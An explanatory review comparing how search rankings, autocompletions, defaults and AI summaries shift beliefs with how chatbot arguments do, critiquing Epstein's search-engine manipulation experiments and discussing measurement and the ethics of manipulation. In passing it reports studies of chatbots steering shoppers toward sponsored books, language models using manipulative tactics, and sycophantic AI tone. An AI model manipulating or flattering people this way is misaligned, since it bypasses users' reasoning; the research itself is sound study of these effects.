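# Do Rankings, Completions and Defaults Shift Beliefs More Than Arguments Made by AI Chatbots?

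## What is being compared and how belief change is measured

Search engines, shopping sites, writing assistants and AI chatbots all affect what people think and do, in two ways. *Ambient suggestion* is influence through the order, wording, completions or preselected options that an interface presents, without an open attempt to convince anyone. *Explicit persuasion* is influence through arguments or claims addressed to a person in support of a stated position. A chatbot built on a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate more text) can argue at length and answer objections as they come up. Researchers have run experiments on both kinds of influence, but with different methods and measures, so the results are hard to compare directly.

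Suppose a city plans to charge drivers for entering its centre, and a resident is deciding whether to support the plan. She searches for it, and the first three results in the ranking come from supporters. A summary above them describes cleaner air but leaves out shopkeepers' complaints. This is an example of *framing*, which means presenting the same matter with different emphasis, wording or selection of facts. When she starts a message to a neighbour with "I think the charge", her phone offers the completion "will be good for the city". The city's consultation form arrives with the box for "I support the plan" already ticked, making support the default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Or she asks a chatbot, which gives her five reasons to back the plan and answers her worries about the cost. The ranking, summary, completion and default are ambient suggestion because,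 unlike the chatbot, they don't argue openly for the plan.

### Placement and content

Rankings and arguments are harder to separate than the example suggests, because a ranking also affects which arguments people read. If the resident stops after three results, the supporters' arguments convinced her, and they may be good arguments, but she read them because of the ranking. A *placement effect* is the change in belief caused by where an item appears, with its content held the same. A *content effect* is the change caused by what the person reads, wherever it appears.

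Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *This Is Not What We Ordered* that earlier experiments on biased search rankings had mixed the effect of order with the effect of quantity, because the favoured side had both the top positions and most of the articles. Draws and colleagues showed everyone ten results, five on each side of a question such as whether zoos should exist, and changed only the order. In the most biased version, every article from one side appeared above every article from the other. Opinions moved about as much under this ordering as under a well-mixed one.

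That counts against the idea that people give an argument extra weight because it came first. It is weaker evidence about ordinary searching, because participants had to spend at least two minutes on the page. Roughly 15% of them still clicked results from sixth place down, whereas earlier research had found about 3% at tenth place. People who don't reach the lower results don't see the opposing arguments. The main analysis also measured how far each person moved in either direction, which is an insensitive way to detect a shift towards the favoured side.

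Shopping data point to the same mechanism. *The Power of Rankings*, an analysis of a field experiment on the travel site Expedia, found that an offer's position affected whether people looked at it, but not whether they bought it once they had looked. Users also influence what they see. *The Narrow Search Effect and How Broadening Search Promotes Belief Updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) found that biased search habits and narrowly optimised algorithms together can reinforce what people already believe, on both Google and ChatGPT.

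Summaries are even harder to classify. Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, found that people adopted both the stance and the reasoning of a highlighted answer on a search page, which looks a lot like being convinced. A chatbot that argues openly also selects which facts to mention and which to put first. If an experiment varies position and content together, researchers can't tell how much each contributed to the combined effect.

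### Beliefs, attitudes and choices

A *belief* is what a person thinks is true, for instance that the charge will cut traffic. An *attitude* is how favourably she judges the charge, and a *choice* is what she picks or does, such as the form she sends back. Each can change without the others. If the resident never noticed the ticked box, she has registered support for the charge without changing her opinion of it. A chatbot may convince her that the charge will cut traffic, but she may still oppose it because she can't afford it.

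People's choices alone don't establish what they believe, or even what they want. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) shows one way to measure these separately. The researchers had people shop for a book and recorded whether they picked a sponsored title, whether they then kept it or swapped it for a $1 bonus, and whether they had noticed any steering. The researchers then revealed the experiment's purpose and which titles were sponsored, and offered the swap again. Where a chatbot had tried to persuade, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points. Some of them seem to have valued their choice less once they knew how it had come about, but the share fell at least somewhat in all four versions with a chatbot, so a second chance at the dollar may account for part of the drop.

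In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured belief on a scale from 0 to 100 and then separately tested whether people would act on it. They asked for a commitment in principle in one task and a commitment of money in another.

### How an experiment isolates an effect

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign participants to groups at random, show the groups different things and compare their answers. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so a difference too large for chance to explain must come from what they saw. The *control condition* is whatever the comparison group saw or did, and every effect is measured relative to it.

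Many studies also ask participants for their belief twice. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants stated their belief, talked for at least three exchanges with a language model that tried to shift it, and stated it again. Participants were randomly assigned to read a warning about the AI first or not, but all of them talked to the model. Comparing the groups therefore measures the effect of the warning. The change from the first answer to the second is evidence about the chatbot's effect, but it is weaker than a randomized comparison because people's answers drift a little when they are asked any question twice.

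Methodologists have long worried that asking people for their views beforehand might alert them to the topic or make them stick to their first answer. *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* reports that Clifford, Sheagley and Piston tested this in 2021 and found that asking twice makes estimates more precise without biasing them.

### One result in four units

In a hypothetical experiment, 1,000 residents (the control group) read a neutral summary of a congestion charge, and another 1,000 read a slanted one. Afterwards, 400 people in the control group support the charge, compared with 500 in the other group.

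| Unit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points (pp) | 50% − 40% | 10 pp |
| Relative change | 10 ÷ 40 | 25% more supporters |
| Odds ratio | (500 ÷ 500) ÷ (400 ÷ 600) | 1.5 |
| Standardised effect (d) | 0.10 ÷ 0.495 | about 0.20 |

The odds are the number of supporters per non-supporter, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. The standardised effect is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (spread) of individual answers. If a yes scores 1 and a no scores 0, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of yeses. This is about 0.49 in the control group and 0.50 in the other group, or roughly 0.495 overall.

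All four lines describe the same result, but "25% more" sounds more impressive than "10 points". The gap between relative change and percentage points widens when the starting level is low. If support had risen from 2% to 3%, the relative change would be 50% and the odds ratio again about 1.5, but the difference would be only one percentage point. Without the starting level, readers can infer very little from an odds ratio or a relative change about how many people changed their minds.

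When a study gives only an odds ratio, the usual conversion is d ≈ ln(odds ratio) × √3 ÷ π. It assumes that people have a continuous inclination towards yes and answer yes once that inclination passes a threshold. For the residents it gives 0.22, close to the 0.20 in the table. For the rise from 2% to 3% it gives about 0.23, while the direct calculation gives 0.06. Both figures are calculated correctly, but they differ because the conversion estimates the change in the underlying inclination, while the direct method measures the change in recorded answers. Converted values are safest when the starting percentage of yes answers is around 50%.

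"Percentage point" can also be confusing because it has two uses. It can mean one unit of difference between two percentages, as above, or one point on a 0 to 100 opinion scale. Suppose the average on such a scale rises from 50 to 55 and individual answers have a standard deviation of 25. Then d is again 0.20, so a 5-point rise in average opinion can be as large an effect as 10 in every 100 people switching sides. The same rise could come from everyone shifting by 5 points or from one person in ten shifting by 50.

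How much to trust these results depends on the sample size. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval (a range built to contain the true effect in 95 of 100 such experiments) runs from about 6 to 14 points. With 100 in each group, the same percentages would give a range from about −4 to 24, which includes zero, meaning no effect.

### What makes studies hard to compare

The choice of control condition can change a result more than the technology does. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the control group read information cards that also favoured one side. The measured effect is therefore what a conversation adds beyond slanted reading, and it should be smaller than the effect measured against people who read nothing. Other designs inflate the effect. If a favourable ranking raises support from 40% to 50% and an unfavourable one lowers it to 30%, comparing the two rankings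 gives a difference of 20 points, although each moved support by only 10.

Comparisons between studies also depend on how settled people's views were at the start. Draws and colleagues chose topics on which most people were unsure, avoided highly politicised ones, and excluded anyone without a mild view on at least one topic. More than half of the 364 people they analysed read about whether obesity is a disease. A mild opinion on that question can probably shift more easily than a view on abortion, so any difference between their results and those of an election study may reflect the topics as much as the methods.

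A fair comparison would also match the amount of exposure and the delay before the final question. A few minutes on a results page, a five-turn chat and several weeks of a changed social media feed are very different amounts of exposure, and feed posts may have a large effect together even if a single post has almost none. The delay matters because most people can repeat an argument they read a minute ago, so an answer given then can't show whether they will still hold the view next month.

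Participants may also guess what the study is for and give the answers they think the researchers want, which is called an experimenter demand effect. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and told a random share of them what the researchers expected. This did not change the results, and even paying people to answer as expected did not consistently change them. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately induced demand in 11 standard tasks to see how far it could shift the answers. Their bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and they call typical demand effects "probably modest". A shift of 0.13 is modest next to a large effect, but it is well over half of the 0.20 in the invented example. A later overview by de Quidt, Vesterlund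 and Wilson, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

*Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, raises the possibility that these numbers are small because participants barely read the material and so don't play along with the researchers. If so, the numbers may not stay small in a chatbot study, where participants have to read and reply for several turns. Participants can also guess the purpose of an AI that argues for one side more easily than that of a reordered list. Any demand effects should therefore inflate the measured effect of explicit persuasion more than that of ambient suggestion.

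Researchers can check afterward whether participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the field experiment reported in *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), 73% of respondents named studying creators' effects on political attitudes as one of its likely purposes. The researchers compared people's claims about voting with official turnout records and found that 28% of participants had said they voted when they hadn't. The effects on political positions were nearly identical for these participants and for those who had reported accurately, which would be unlikely if the effects came from a wish to please the researchers.

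### Persuasion, nudging and manipulation

Measuring an influence's effect on beliefs doesn't show whether the influence was fair. Rational persuasion offers a person reasons and evidence to weigh, while coercion leaves her no acceptable alternative. Manipulation is usually considered distinct from both because it bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason about the decision. A *nudge*, a term from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, is a subtle, non-coercive influence that someone deliberately introduces to get people to choose better. Defaults are a standard example.

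Philosophers disagree about whether nudges manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses a surgeon who tells patients that an operation has a 90% survival rate, because more of them seem to agree to it than when they hear of a 10% fatality rate. One defence is that the surgeon has to present the figure one way or the other, just as a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. The entry compares this to a crowded subway car, where some bumping is inevitable but that doesn't excuse a man who uses it to shove a rival for a job out of the door. The comparison refutes the argument that whatever is unavoidable is harmless, but it doesn't show that the surgeon did wrong, since the rival is harmed and the patient may well benefit. The same debate applies to rankings, because every list has a first item.

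Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This influential view would count much ambient suggestion as manipulative, since someone reading a ranked list sees which article comes first but not why. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that hiddenness is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. The target of a guilt trip is manipulated but often knows exactly what is going on. A patient doesn't notice what the assisting nurse does to him during surgery, but the nurse isn't manipulating him.

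A defender of the view that manipulation must be hidden can answer that someone who sees through a guilt trip and gives in has acted on a bad reason or, if he couldn't resist, has been coerced. That is consistent, but it also excludes nagging and open peer pressure, which most people would call manipulative. Klenk grants that requiring hiddenness is attractive because it clearly separates manipulation from coercion, but he distinguishes them differently. On his account, manipulation is careless influence, in which the manipulator wants an effect and doesn't care whether the method shows the target any reasons for it. Klenk's later *Rethinking Manipulation* calls this "indifference" because "carelessness" suggested laziness to people, when many manipulators plan with great care.

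Whether software can manipulate people depends on the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out layouts and notifications and keeps whichever ones raise purchases, or votes for a candidate. It may settle on tricks that anyone would call manipulative if a person used them, though no person chose them. If manipulation requires intent, the algorithm doesn't manipulate. Some philosophers use the term more loosely. On Klenk's account, the algorithm does manipulate, because it selects layouts without regard to whether they give people reasons. A related proposal attributes the fault to the designer's failure to take care.

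Ambient suggestion and open argument can each be manipulative or not. An alphabetical list is a harmless ambient suggestion, while a chatbot that argues openly can still invent facts or promote a sponsor it never mentions. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as circumventing or degrading a person's capacity to reason, and treat nudging as related but distinct. They also separate a model's *propensity*, how often it uses manipulative tactics, from its *efficacy*, how much people's beliefs or behaviour change as a result.

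## Biased search rankings and search suggestions

In 2015, the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published the best-known experiments on ambient suggestion in politics, in a paper that Epstein (2023) later reprinted in testimony to the US Senate. In five experiments, 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India searched for information about candidates and tended to move towards whichever candidate the top results favoured. Epstein and Robertson called this the *search engine manipulation effect*.

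### The same pages in a different order

Participants first read short biographies of the candidates, rated how much they liked and trusted each one, and said whom they would vote for if they had to choose that day. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates on Kadoodle, a mock search engine with 30 real results over five pages, before answering the same questions again.

All participants could open the same 30 web pages, and only the order differed between groups. Independent raters had scored how strongly each page favoured either candidate. One group saw the pages that most favoured candidate A at the top, neutral pages in the middle and those that most favoured candidate B at the bottom. Another group saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither.

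The first three experiments took place in San Diego with 102 people each. Epstein and Robertson used the 2010 contest for Australian prime minister, between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, because Americans were unlikely to have opinions about it. Participants rated their familiarity with the candidates at 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. The fourth experiment used the same candidates and was conducted online with 2,100 people from all 50 US states. The fifth took place in India during the 2014 national election, with 2,150 people who had not yet voted. They knew the candidates well, and each saw a ranking that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi, with no neutral ranking for comparison.

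Epstein and Robertson also tried to hide the bias. In the second San Diego experiment, they swapped the 4th result with the 27th, so that one page favouring the other candidate appeared on the first screen. In the third, they swapped the 3rd result with the 28th, which put the opposing page where more people would see it. The share of people who showed no awareness of the bias rose from 75% without a swap to 85% with the first swap and 100% with the second. In India, it was 99.5%.

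These figures depend on an indirect question. The researchers asked participants whether anything about the results had "bothered" them, and counted them as aware only if they said yes and then described the bias in their own words. They didn't ask about bias directly because that might have suggested it to participants, and they concede that they probably missed some people who noticed.

### What a 37% shift means

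Epstein and Robertson's headline measure is *vote manipulation power*, or VMP. If x people in the biased groups support the favoured candidate before searching and x′ support that candidate afterwards, then

VMP = (x′ − x) ÷ x.

In the large online experiment, 1,400 people saw a biased ranking. Before the search, 701 of them chose the candidate their ranking would favour, and afterwards 961 did. The VMP is the increase of 260 divided by the original 701, or 37.1%. But the increase is 18.6% of all 1,400 people. In a group of 100 that starts out evenly split, a VMP of 37% would raise the favoured candidate's support from 50 people to about 68.

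In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig argued that VMP strongly exaggerates the effect because it adds the shifts towards both candidates instead of averaging them. In the online experiment, support for Gillard rose by 25 points under the ranking that favoured her, and support for Abbott rose by 13 points under his. These shifts add up to about 37 points and average about 19. VMP is correct as a relative increase, since the favoured candidates did end up with 37% more supporters. But later in their paper, Epstein and Robertson wrongly describe it as "the proportion of those undecided voters who can be swayed", which is only half the VMP when support starts out even.

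Zweig also objected that Epstein and Robertson did not use the control group as a baseline. About 6% of that group shifted to Gillard after seeing a balanced list, so part of her gain in the group shown the ranking that favoured her was not caused by the ranking. Measured against the control group's final votes, a favourable ranking added 16 points to Gillard's vote and 21 to Abbott's. Using this baseline changes the estimate for each candidate but barely changes the average, which is still about 18.6 points, because in a two-way choice any shift towards one candidate is a shift away from the other.

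In India the effect was much smaller. The number of people choosing the favoured candidate rose from 728 to 805 out of 2,150, an increase of 3.6 percentage points and a VMP of 10.6%. Zweig calculates an effect of between 2% and 4% of voters, depending on the candidate.

Epstein and Robertson's summary nevertheless reports shifts of "20% or more". They got close to that figure in India by removing 56 participants who had first supported and then abandoned the favoured candidate, which raised the VMP to 19.8%. They argue that a search company could learn to recognise such voters and wouldn't show them the biased ranking. But the researchers identified these participants from their final answers, which a company wouldn't have in advance. Removing them discards everyone who moved away from the favoured candidate while keeping all 133 people who moved towards him.

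Epstein's often-repeated figure of 80% comes from a single subgroup, moderate Republicans in the American online experiment. The subgroup must have been small, because its confidence interval runs from 62.5% to 97.5%. Zweig, who places the figure in the Indian experiment, compares searching through many subgroups for such a result to throwing a die until a long run of sixes turns up.

### Warning people about the ranking

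In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the online experiment using David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main rivals in the 2015 British election, as the candidates. The 3,600 participants, most of them American, were split equally among three experiments. In the experiment without a warning, 800 people saw a biased ranking and the VMP was 39.0%, or 19 percentage points, which is very close to the earlier result.

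In another experiment, a banner above the results warned people that the ranking favoured a particular candidate. This cut the VMP to 22.1%, or 11 points. In the remaining experiment, which added a label beside each result showing which candidate it favoured, the VMP fell to 13.8%, or 6.5 points. The labels also made clicks and reading time jump at the 16th result, where the list switched to favouring the other candidate.

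The warnings mostly worked by reducing the number of people who moved towards the favoured candidate, from 182 without a warning to 120 with the banner and 102 with the labels. The number who moved away from that candidate rose from 29 without a warning to 32 with the banner and 50 with the labels. Epstein and colleagues suggest that some people were reacting against an attempt to influence them. If so, part of the improvement under the labels came from pushing people in the opposite direction rather than helping them weigh the pages evenly.

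The same experiments show that the awareness question detects little of people's awareness. Everyone in the banner group could read that the ranking was biased, but only 21.5% counted as aware of it. The share of people who notice an unannounced bias could therefore be well above the roughly 8% recorded in the large American experiments.

Epstein and colleagues also report that, without a warning, people who noticed the bias shifted further (a VMP of 67.9%) than those who didn't (36.8%). They suggest that the people who noticed it took the ranking as an endorsement. That is possible, but the researchers didn't assign awareness at random, and someone who reads more of the pages has more chances both to notice the bias and to change their vote.

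According to the paper, only a list that alternated between the candidates eliminated the effect completely. This is almost true by definition, because an alternating list has no favoured candidate for people to move towards.

### Other topics and repeated searches

Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, used the same method on questions unrelated to elections. They asked 1,137 Americans whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking (a way of extracting gas and oil from rock) is helpful or dangerous, or whether people are born gay or choose to be. Only people who said they had no strong beliefs on the topic could take part. Support for the favoured view rose by 25.0% (about 13 percentage points) for artificial intelligence, 30.9% (about 15 points) for fracking and 17.8% (about 10 points) for sexual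 orientation. The data date from March 2016, before most people had used an AI chatbot, so the result for artificial intelligence may not hold now that many more people have a view.

In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) tested whether repetition adds to the shift. In May 2016 they recruited Americans who were undecided about that year's presidential election and had some of them search three times, with results biased towards the same candidate each time. The VMP was 14.3% after the first search, 20.2% after the second and 22.6% after the third. If support started out even, the favoured candidate gained about 7 points after one search and about 11 after three. The researchers call this growth the *multiple exposure effect*.

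*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a follow-up from the same group, describes the combined impact of repeated exposure as additive. The results of the search experiment don't fit that description well, because the second search added 5.9 to the VMP and the third only 2.4. People also had fewer new pages to read each time, with 30 in the first search, 20 in the second and 10 in the third. The experiment therefore can't show whether repetition was becoming less effective or people were running out of new things to read. It also provides little evidence about ordinary exposure over weeks or months, since the searches followed one another within one experiment.

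Epstein, Newland and Tang found much larger effects in simulations of Twitter and of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. After three rounds of biased answers from the simulated Alexa, the VMP reached 98.6%. From an even split, that would leave about one person in 100 supporting the other candidate. But the biased answers changed what people heard, so the experiment is not evidence about the effect of reordering a list.

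The table compares the ranking experiments, with each VMP converted into percentage points. Familiarity is the average of participants' ratings, from 1 to 10, of how familiar they were with the candidates or with the arguments on each side.

| Source and topic | People who saw a biased ranking | VMP | Rise in percentage points | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues, British candidates | 800 | 39.0% | 19.1 | 5.2 and 2.8 |
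| Epstein and Robertson, Australian candidates, online | 1,400 | 37.1% | 18.6 | 1.9 |
| Epstein and Li, fracking | 286 | 30.9% | 14.7 | 3.6 and 4.2 |
| Epstein and Li, artificial intelligence | 246 | 25.0% | 12.6 | 3.1 |
| Epstein and Li, sexual orientation | 252 | 17.8% | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| Epstein, Newland and Tang, US candidates, first search | 176 | 14.3% | about 7 | 8.1 and 8.0 |
| Epstein and Robertson, Indian candidates | 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.6 | 7.7 to 8.5 |

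Rankings moved people most when they knew little about the candidates. The experiments differ in other ways (the Indian one had three candidates, for example), so familiarity may not explain the whole pattern. But the pattern also appears within a single experiment, in which Americans judged the Australian candidates. The VMP was 38.7% for people with low familiarity and 19.3% for those with high familiarity.

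People who have just heard of two candidates also start with weak preferences, which are not much like settled political ones. In the British experiment without warnings, 91 of the 400 people who saw the alternating list, almost a quarter, changed their vote after a few minutes of balanced reading.

### Whether order itself does the work

A biased ranking might change minds because people trust a page more when it ranks high, or because they read only the top few pages, which all take the same side. Epstein favours the trust explanation. Epstein and Li say that about 86% of searches are for simple facts, and that the answer is almost always in the top result. They argue that people therefore learn every day that higher results are better, and apply that lesson to questions that have no simple answer.

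Epstein's experiments can't separate these explanations. Without a mask, all six results on the first screen favoured one candidate, and pages favouring the other appeared only in the second half of the list. People who read only the first screen saw only the case for that candidate, whatever they thought of the ranking.

Draws and colleagues used a balanced list to avoid this problem. Their preregistered main test found no effect of order. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about 8.6 times as likely if order made no difference as if it did.

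Counting movement in either direction, as that test does, would have missed almost all of the ranking's effect in the British data. About 26% of the people who saw a biased ranking changed their vote, compared with 23% of those who saw the alternating list. But the biased ranking moved support by 19 points, mainly by affecting the direction in which people changed.

In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Draws and colleagues did look at the direction of opinion change. Under the most biased order, people moved an average of 0.50 points on a seven-point scale towards the supporting side when supporting articles came first, and 0.17 points towards the opposing side when opposing articles came first. Supporting articles made up 74% of what people opened in the first case and 32% in the second. So the ranking probably did shift opinions, and the shift went along with a difference in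 what people read.

The most direct evidence against learned trust in high ranks comes from 77 participants who opened the same number of articles from each side. If people gave extra weight to a high rank, these participants should still have leaned towards the side at the top. Draws and colleagues found no such effect. With so few people, they could easily have missed a small one, and readers who choose to open both sides equally may be unusual.

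Among all participants who opened at least one article, those who opened a larger share of supporting articles moved further towards support (a correlation of 0.34). Their earlier leanings did not predict which side they read, which suggests they were not just picking articles they already agreed with. In the warning experiments, people who searched more deeply shifted less. This evidence favours one-sided reading over trust in the order as the explanation for the shift, though the analyses that support it most directly are small or exploratory.

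Epstein's group has not really answered this finding. Epstein and Li list the study by Draws and colleagues among those that replicated the effect "partially or fully", but they don't mention that its planned test found no effect. The unplanned analysis gives them some basis for "partially".

Draws and colleagues cite earlier experiments by other researchers outside Epstein's group, on vaccination and medical treatments, in which people also moved towards the view that a biased results page favoured. Like Epstein's experiments, these did not separate the effect of the order of results from the effect of how many results favoured each view.

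In *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) showed 483 people the rankings from Draws and colleagues. They found that the slant of the material affected how attitudes changed, and that attitudes changed less on highly controversial topics such as abortion than on milder ones such as whether obesity is a disease. Participants also saw an AI-generated overview and listened to an AI-generated podcast, which was slanted in the biased conditions, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking either.

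### Search suggestions

A search engine can influence people before it shows any results, through the completions it offers while they type. Epstein and coauthors named this the *search suggestion effect* in a 2023 preprint. Epstein and Li cite that work for the claims that suggestions can shift opinions and that results are more influential when the suggestions share their slant. They report something similar for the answer boxes above search results.

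A search suggestion could influence people directly through its wording, or indirectly by changing which pages they read. The resident in the earlier example might type "congestion charge" and see "congestion charge ruins small shops" underneath. She may take this as a hint that the charge does ruin shops, even if she never clicks on it. Or she may click and get a page of results that mostly agree. To tell these effects apart, an experiment would have to vary the suggestions while keeping the results the same, and then vary them again while letting the results change with the suggestion.

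The ranking experiments provide little evidence about this because they gave people no such choice. In the British experiment, the search box already contained both candidates' names, and participants could not change the query. Draws and colleagues did let people choose from 14 queries, but the choice did not affect the results they saw. About 82% picked a neutral query, 12% picked one that leaned towards support and 7% picked one that leaned against. Most people apparently don't choose a slanted query when a neutral one is available. More people might use a slanted query if a search engine offered only slanted completions, particularly if they had no clear question in mind.

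### From the laboratory to an election

Epstein and Robertson offer a formula for the largest winning margin that a biased ranking could overturn in a two-candidate race:

W = i × u × VMP,

where i is the share of voters who are online and u is the share of those who are undecided. In their example, 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and the VMP is 25%, which gives a margin of 2%.

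Zweig rejects this use of VMP, but the arithmetic works if undecided voters start out evenly split. If 80 of 1,000 voters are online and undecided, 40 lean towards each candidate. A VMP of 25% raises the favoured candidate's support from 40 to 50 and leaves the rival with 30. The ten voters who switched create a lead of 20 votes, or 2% of the electorate, because each switch adds a vote to one candidate and takes one from the other.

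With the VMP of 10.6% from India, about 0.4% of all voters would change sides. Epstein and Robertson compare their effect with an estimate that the arrival of the Fox News channel moved between 0.4% and 0.7% of votes to conservative candidates in 2000, and they call the Fox effect small by comparison. When both are measured as shares of all voters, the Indian result is about the same size as the Fox effect. A shift of that size could still decide a very close race, such as the Australian election used in their experiments, which had a margin of 0.24%.

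The formula also assumes that every undecided voter who is online sees the biased ranking and reads as attentively as the participants did. The participants were told to research the candidates, and those in the British experiment were told that the goal was to work out who deserved their vote. The formula also assumes that the shift lasts until election day, but Epstein and Robertson measured opinions only straight after the search and acknowledge that they can't rule out a temporary effect.

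They reply that a real search engine could show people biased results for months. They also argue that a campaign can answer a rival's advertisement with its own but cannot counter a dominant search engine's ranking. The second is a good point about the ranking itself, but voters also hear about candidates from other sources, and the smaller effects for well-known candidates suggest that this matters.

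Epstein's group has described the size of the effect in conflicting ways. In 2017, Epstein and colleagues called their results an upper bound, because they had used the most slanted pages they could find and participants who were unlikely to have strong opinions. In 2025, Epstein, Newland and Tang wrote that the earlier experiments may have underestimated the effect, because each person searched only once. They also mentioned one author's criticism of VMP and noted that the criticism had not been peer reviewed, but they didn't respond to the arithmetic.

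Epstein went much further in ProMarket, saying that Google has likely been determining the outcomes of "upwards of 25 percent" of the world's national elections. The 2015 paper gives a similar figure for close elections, reporting that nearly 25% of national elections end with a margin under 3%. These are the elections that a biased ranking could have decided. Showing that Google decided them would require evidence that its results favoured the winner in each case, and by enough to make up the margin. The experiments can't supply that evidence, because the researchers introduced the bias into the rankings they tested.

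## AI summaries placed above search results and reviews

Google, Amazon and many other companies now show a short summary written by a language model above the search results or customer reviews it condenses. A search ranking affects which pages people open, but they still have to read those pages to learn anything, which a summary may make unnecessary. The summary could influence people through its placement, its content or both.

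*The Answer Bot Effect* (Epstein, 2022) tested answer boxes above search results, an older version of AI summaries. The boxes shifted undecided participants' voting preferences by up to 38.6%, and people searched for less time and clicked fewer results when a box appeared. If that percentage is vote manipulation power (VMP), as in most of Epstein's work, it equals a shift of about 19 percentage points from an even split. The figure combines the effects of the box's placement and its content.

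### The same results with and without a summary

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, varied the position of an AI summary separately from its content. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone with the same topic saw the same 12 results in random order. Four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. A control group of 396 people saw only these results. The other participants also saw a summary of about 100 words, at the top or in the middle of the page, that covered only the benefits or only the harms. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the summaries from the results on the page, so the summaries added no information, according to the researchers.

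Comparing pages with and without a summary measures a content effect, here the effect of reading one side's points again in a tidy paragraph. Comparing pages with the same summary at the top and in the middle measures a placement effect. The experiment can't separate the parts of the content effect, including the repetition, the choice of points and the "AI Overview" label.

The table gives the results as standardised effects (d). Positive numbers indicate shifts towards the position the summary supports, and asterisks mark differences that chance alone is unlikely to explain.

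| Outcome | Benefit summary vs none | Harm summary vs none | Benefit summary, top vs middle | Harm summary, top vs middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25* | 0.27* | 0.10 | 0.17* |
| Intention to consume | 0.09 | 0.21* | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Policy support | 0.04 | 0.23* | −0.02 | 0.07 |

On the six-point attitude scale, a summary of benefits raised the average by 0.38 and a summary of harms lowered it by 0.40, or about 8 points each on a scale from 0 to 100. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top increased the effect by 3 points out of 100 for benefits and 5 for harms. Both kinds of summary still moved average attitudes by roughly 0.3 points on the six-point scale when placed in the middle, so a one-sided summary can shift attitudes without the top position, though the top position probably helps.

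It isn't clear why a summary has more effect at the top of the page. About 78% of people with a summary at the top said they had noticed and read it, compared with about 73% of those with one in the middle. That gap looks too small to explain the whole placement effect, so order itself may also matter. In ordinary search results, one-sided reading explained the shift better than order did. The placement estimates are imprecise, though, and people's reports about the summary are unreliable, since about 20% of participants were wrong about whether their page had one. Excluding those participants did not change the pattern of results.

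People shown a summary also spent longer on the page, about 99 seconds on average compared with 86 in the control group. Xu and colleagues report no significant difference in reading time across the five separate groups, but pooling the four summary groups makes the difference significant. Extra reading can't explain the main result, because summaries of benefits and harms moved attitudes in opposite directions.

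Intentions and policy support moved less than attitudes, and only the summaries of harms clearly moved them. Xu and colleagues still count their hypotheses about the presence of a summary as supported for all three outcomes, but they tested benefits and harms jointly, and the harm summaries alone can produce a positive result in a joint test. They chose this method after preregistering the study. The policy question asked about support for restrictions, yet the score fell after a summary of harms. The researchers describe this as a shift towards the summary, so they presumably reversed the scale.

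Evidence from real shoppers also suggests modest effects on behavior. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues randomly varied the review summaries shown to 152,634 people on a car-selling site in Asia. People requested a dealer appointment for 2.5% of the cars they viewed when the summary listed strengths and weaknesses, and for 2.7% when it listed only strengths. They bought 70 cars in the first case and 85 in the second, a difference that chance could explain. Adding the label "AI-Generated" to the balanced summary raised appointment requests to 3.0% but cut purchases from 70 to 38. Choi and colleagues think the label made both the strengths and the weaknesses more credible, and that the weaknesses mattered more once people had to commit about $62,000.

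### Familiarity, trust and flattery

In the ranking experiments, people who knew little about the candidates shifted most. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern for summaries of benefits, which had more effect on the attitudes and intentions of people less familiar with the topic. Familiarity did not clearly change how summaries of harms affected attitudes.

Summaries of benefits also had more effect on people who trusted AI. Each extra point of trust on a six-point scale went with an additional shift in attitude of about 0.25 points, which is large next to the average effect of 0.38. For summaries of harms, trust made a difference to intentions and policy support but not to attitudes. However, participants rated their familiarity and trust after seeing the page, so those who found the summary convincing may have reported more trust in AI for that reason.

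*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), a preprint from August, found the opposite pattern for trust. Participants used AI-supported search to learn about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. The researchers randomly varied whether the information favoured or opposed the system, and whether the AI's tone was neutral or highly sycophantic (flattering and eager to please). The slant strongly affected attitudes, though this compares the two slants with each other, not with a neutral page.

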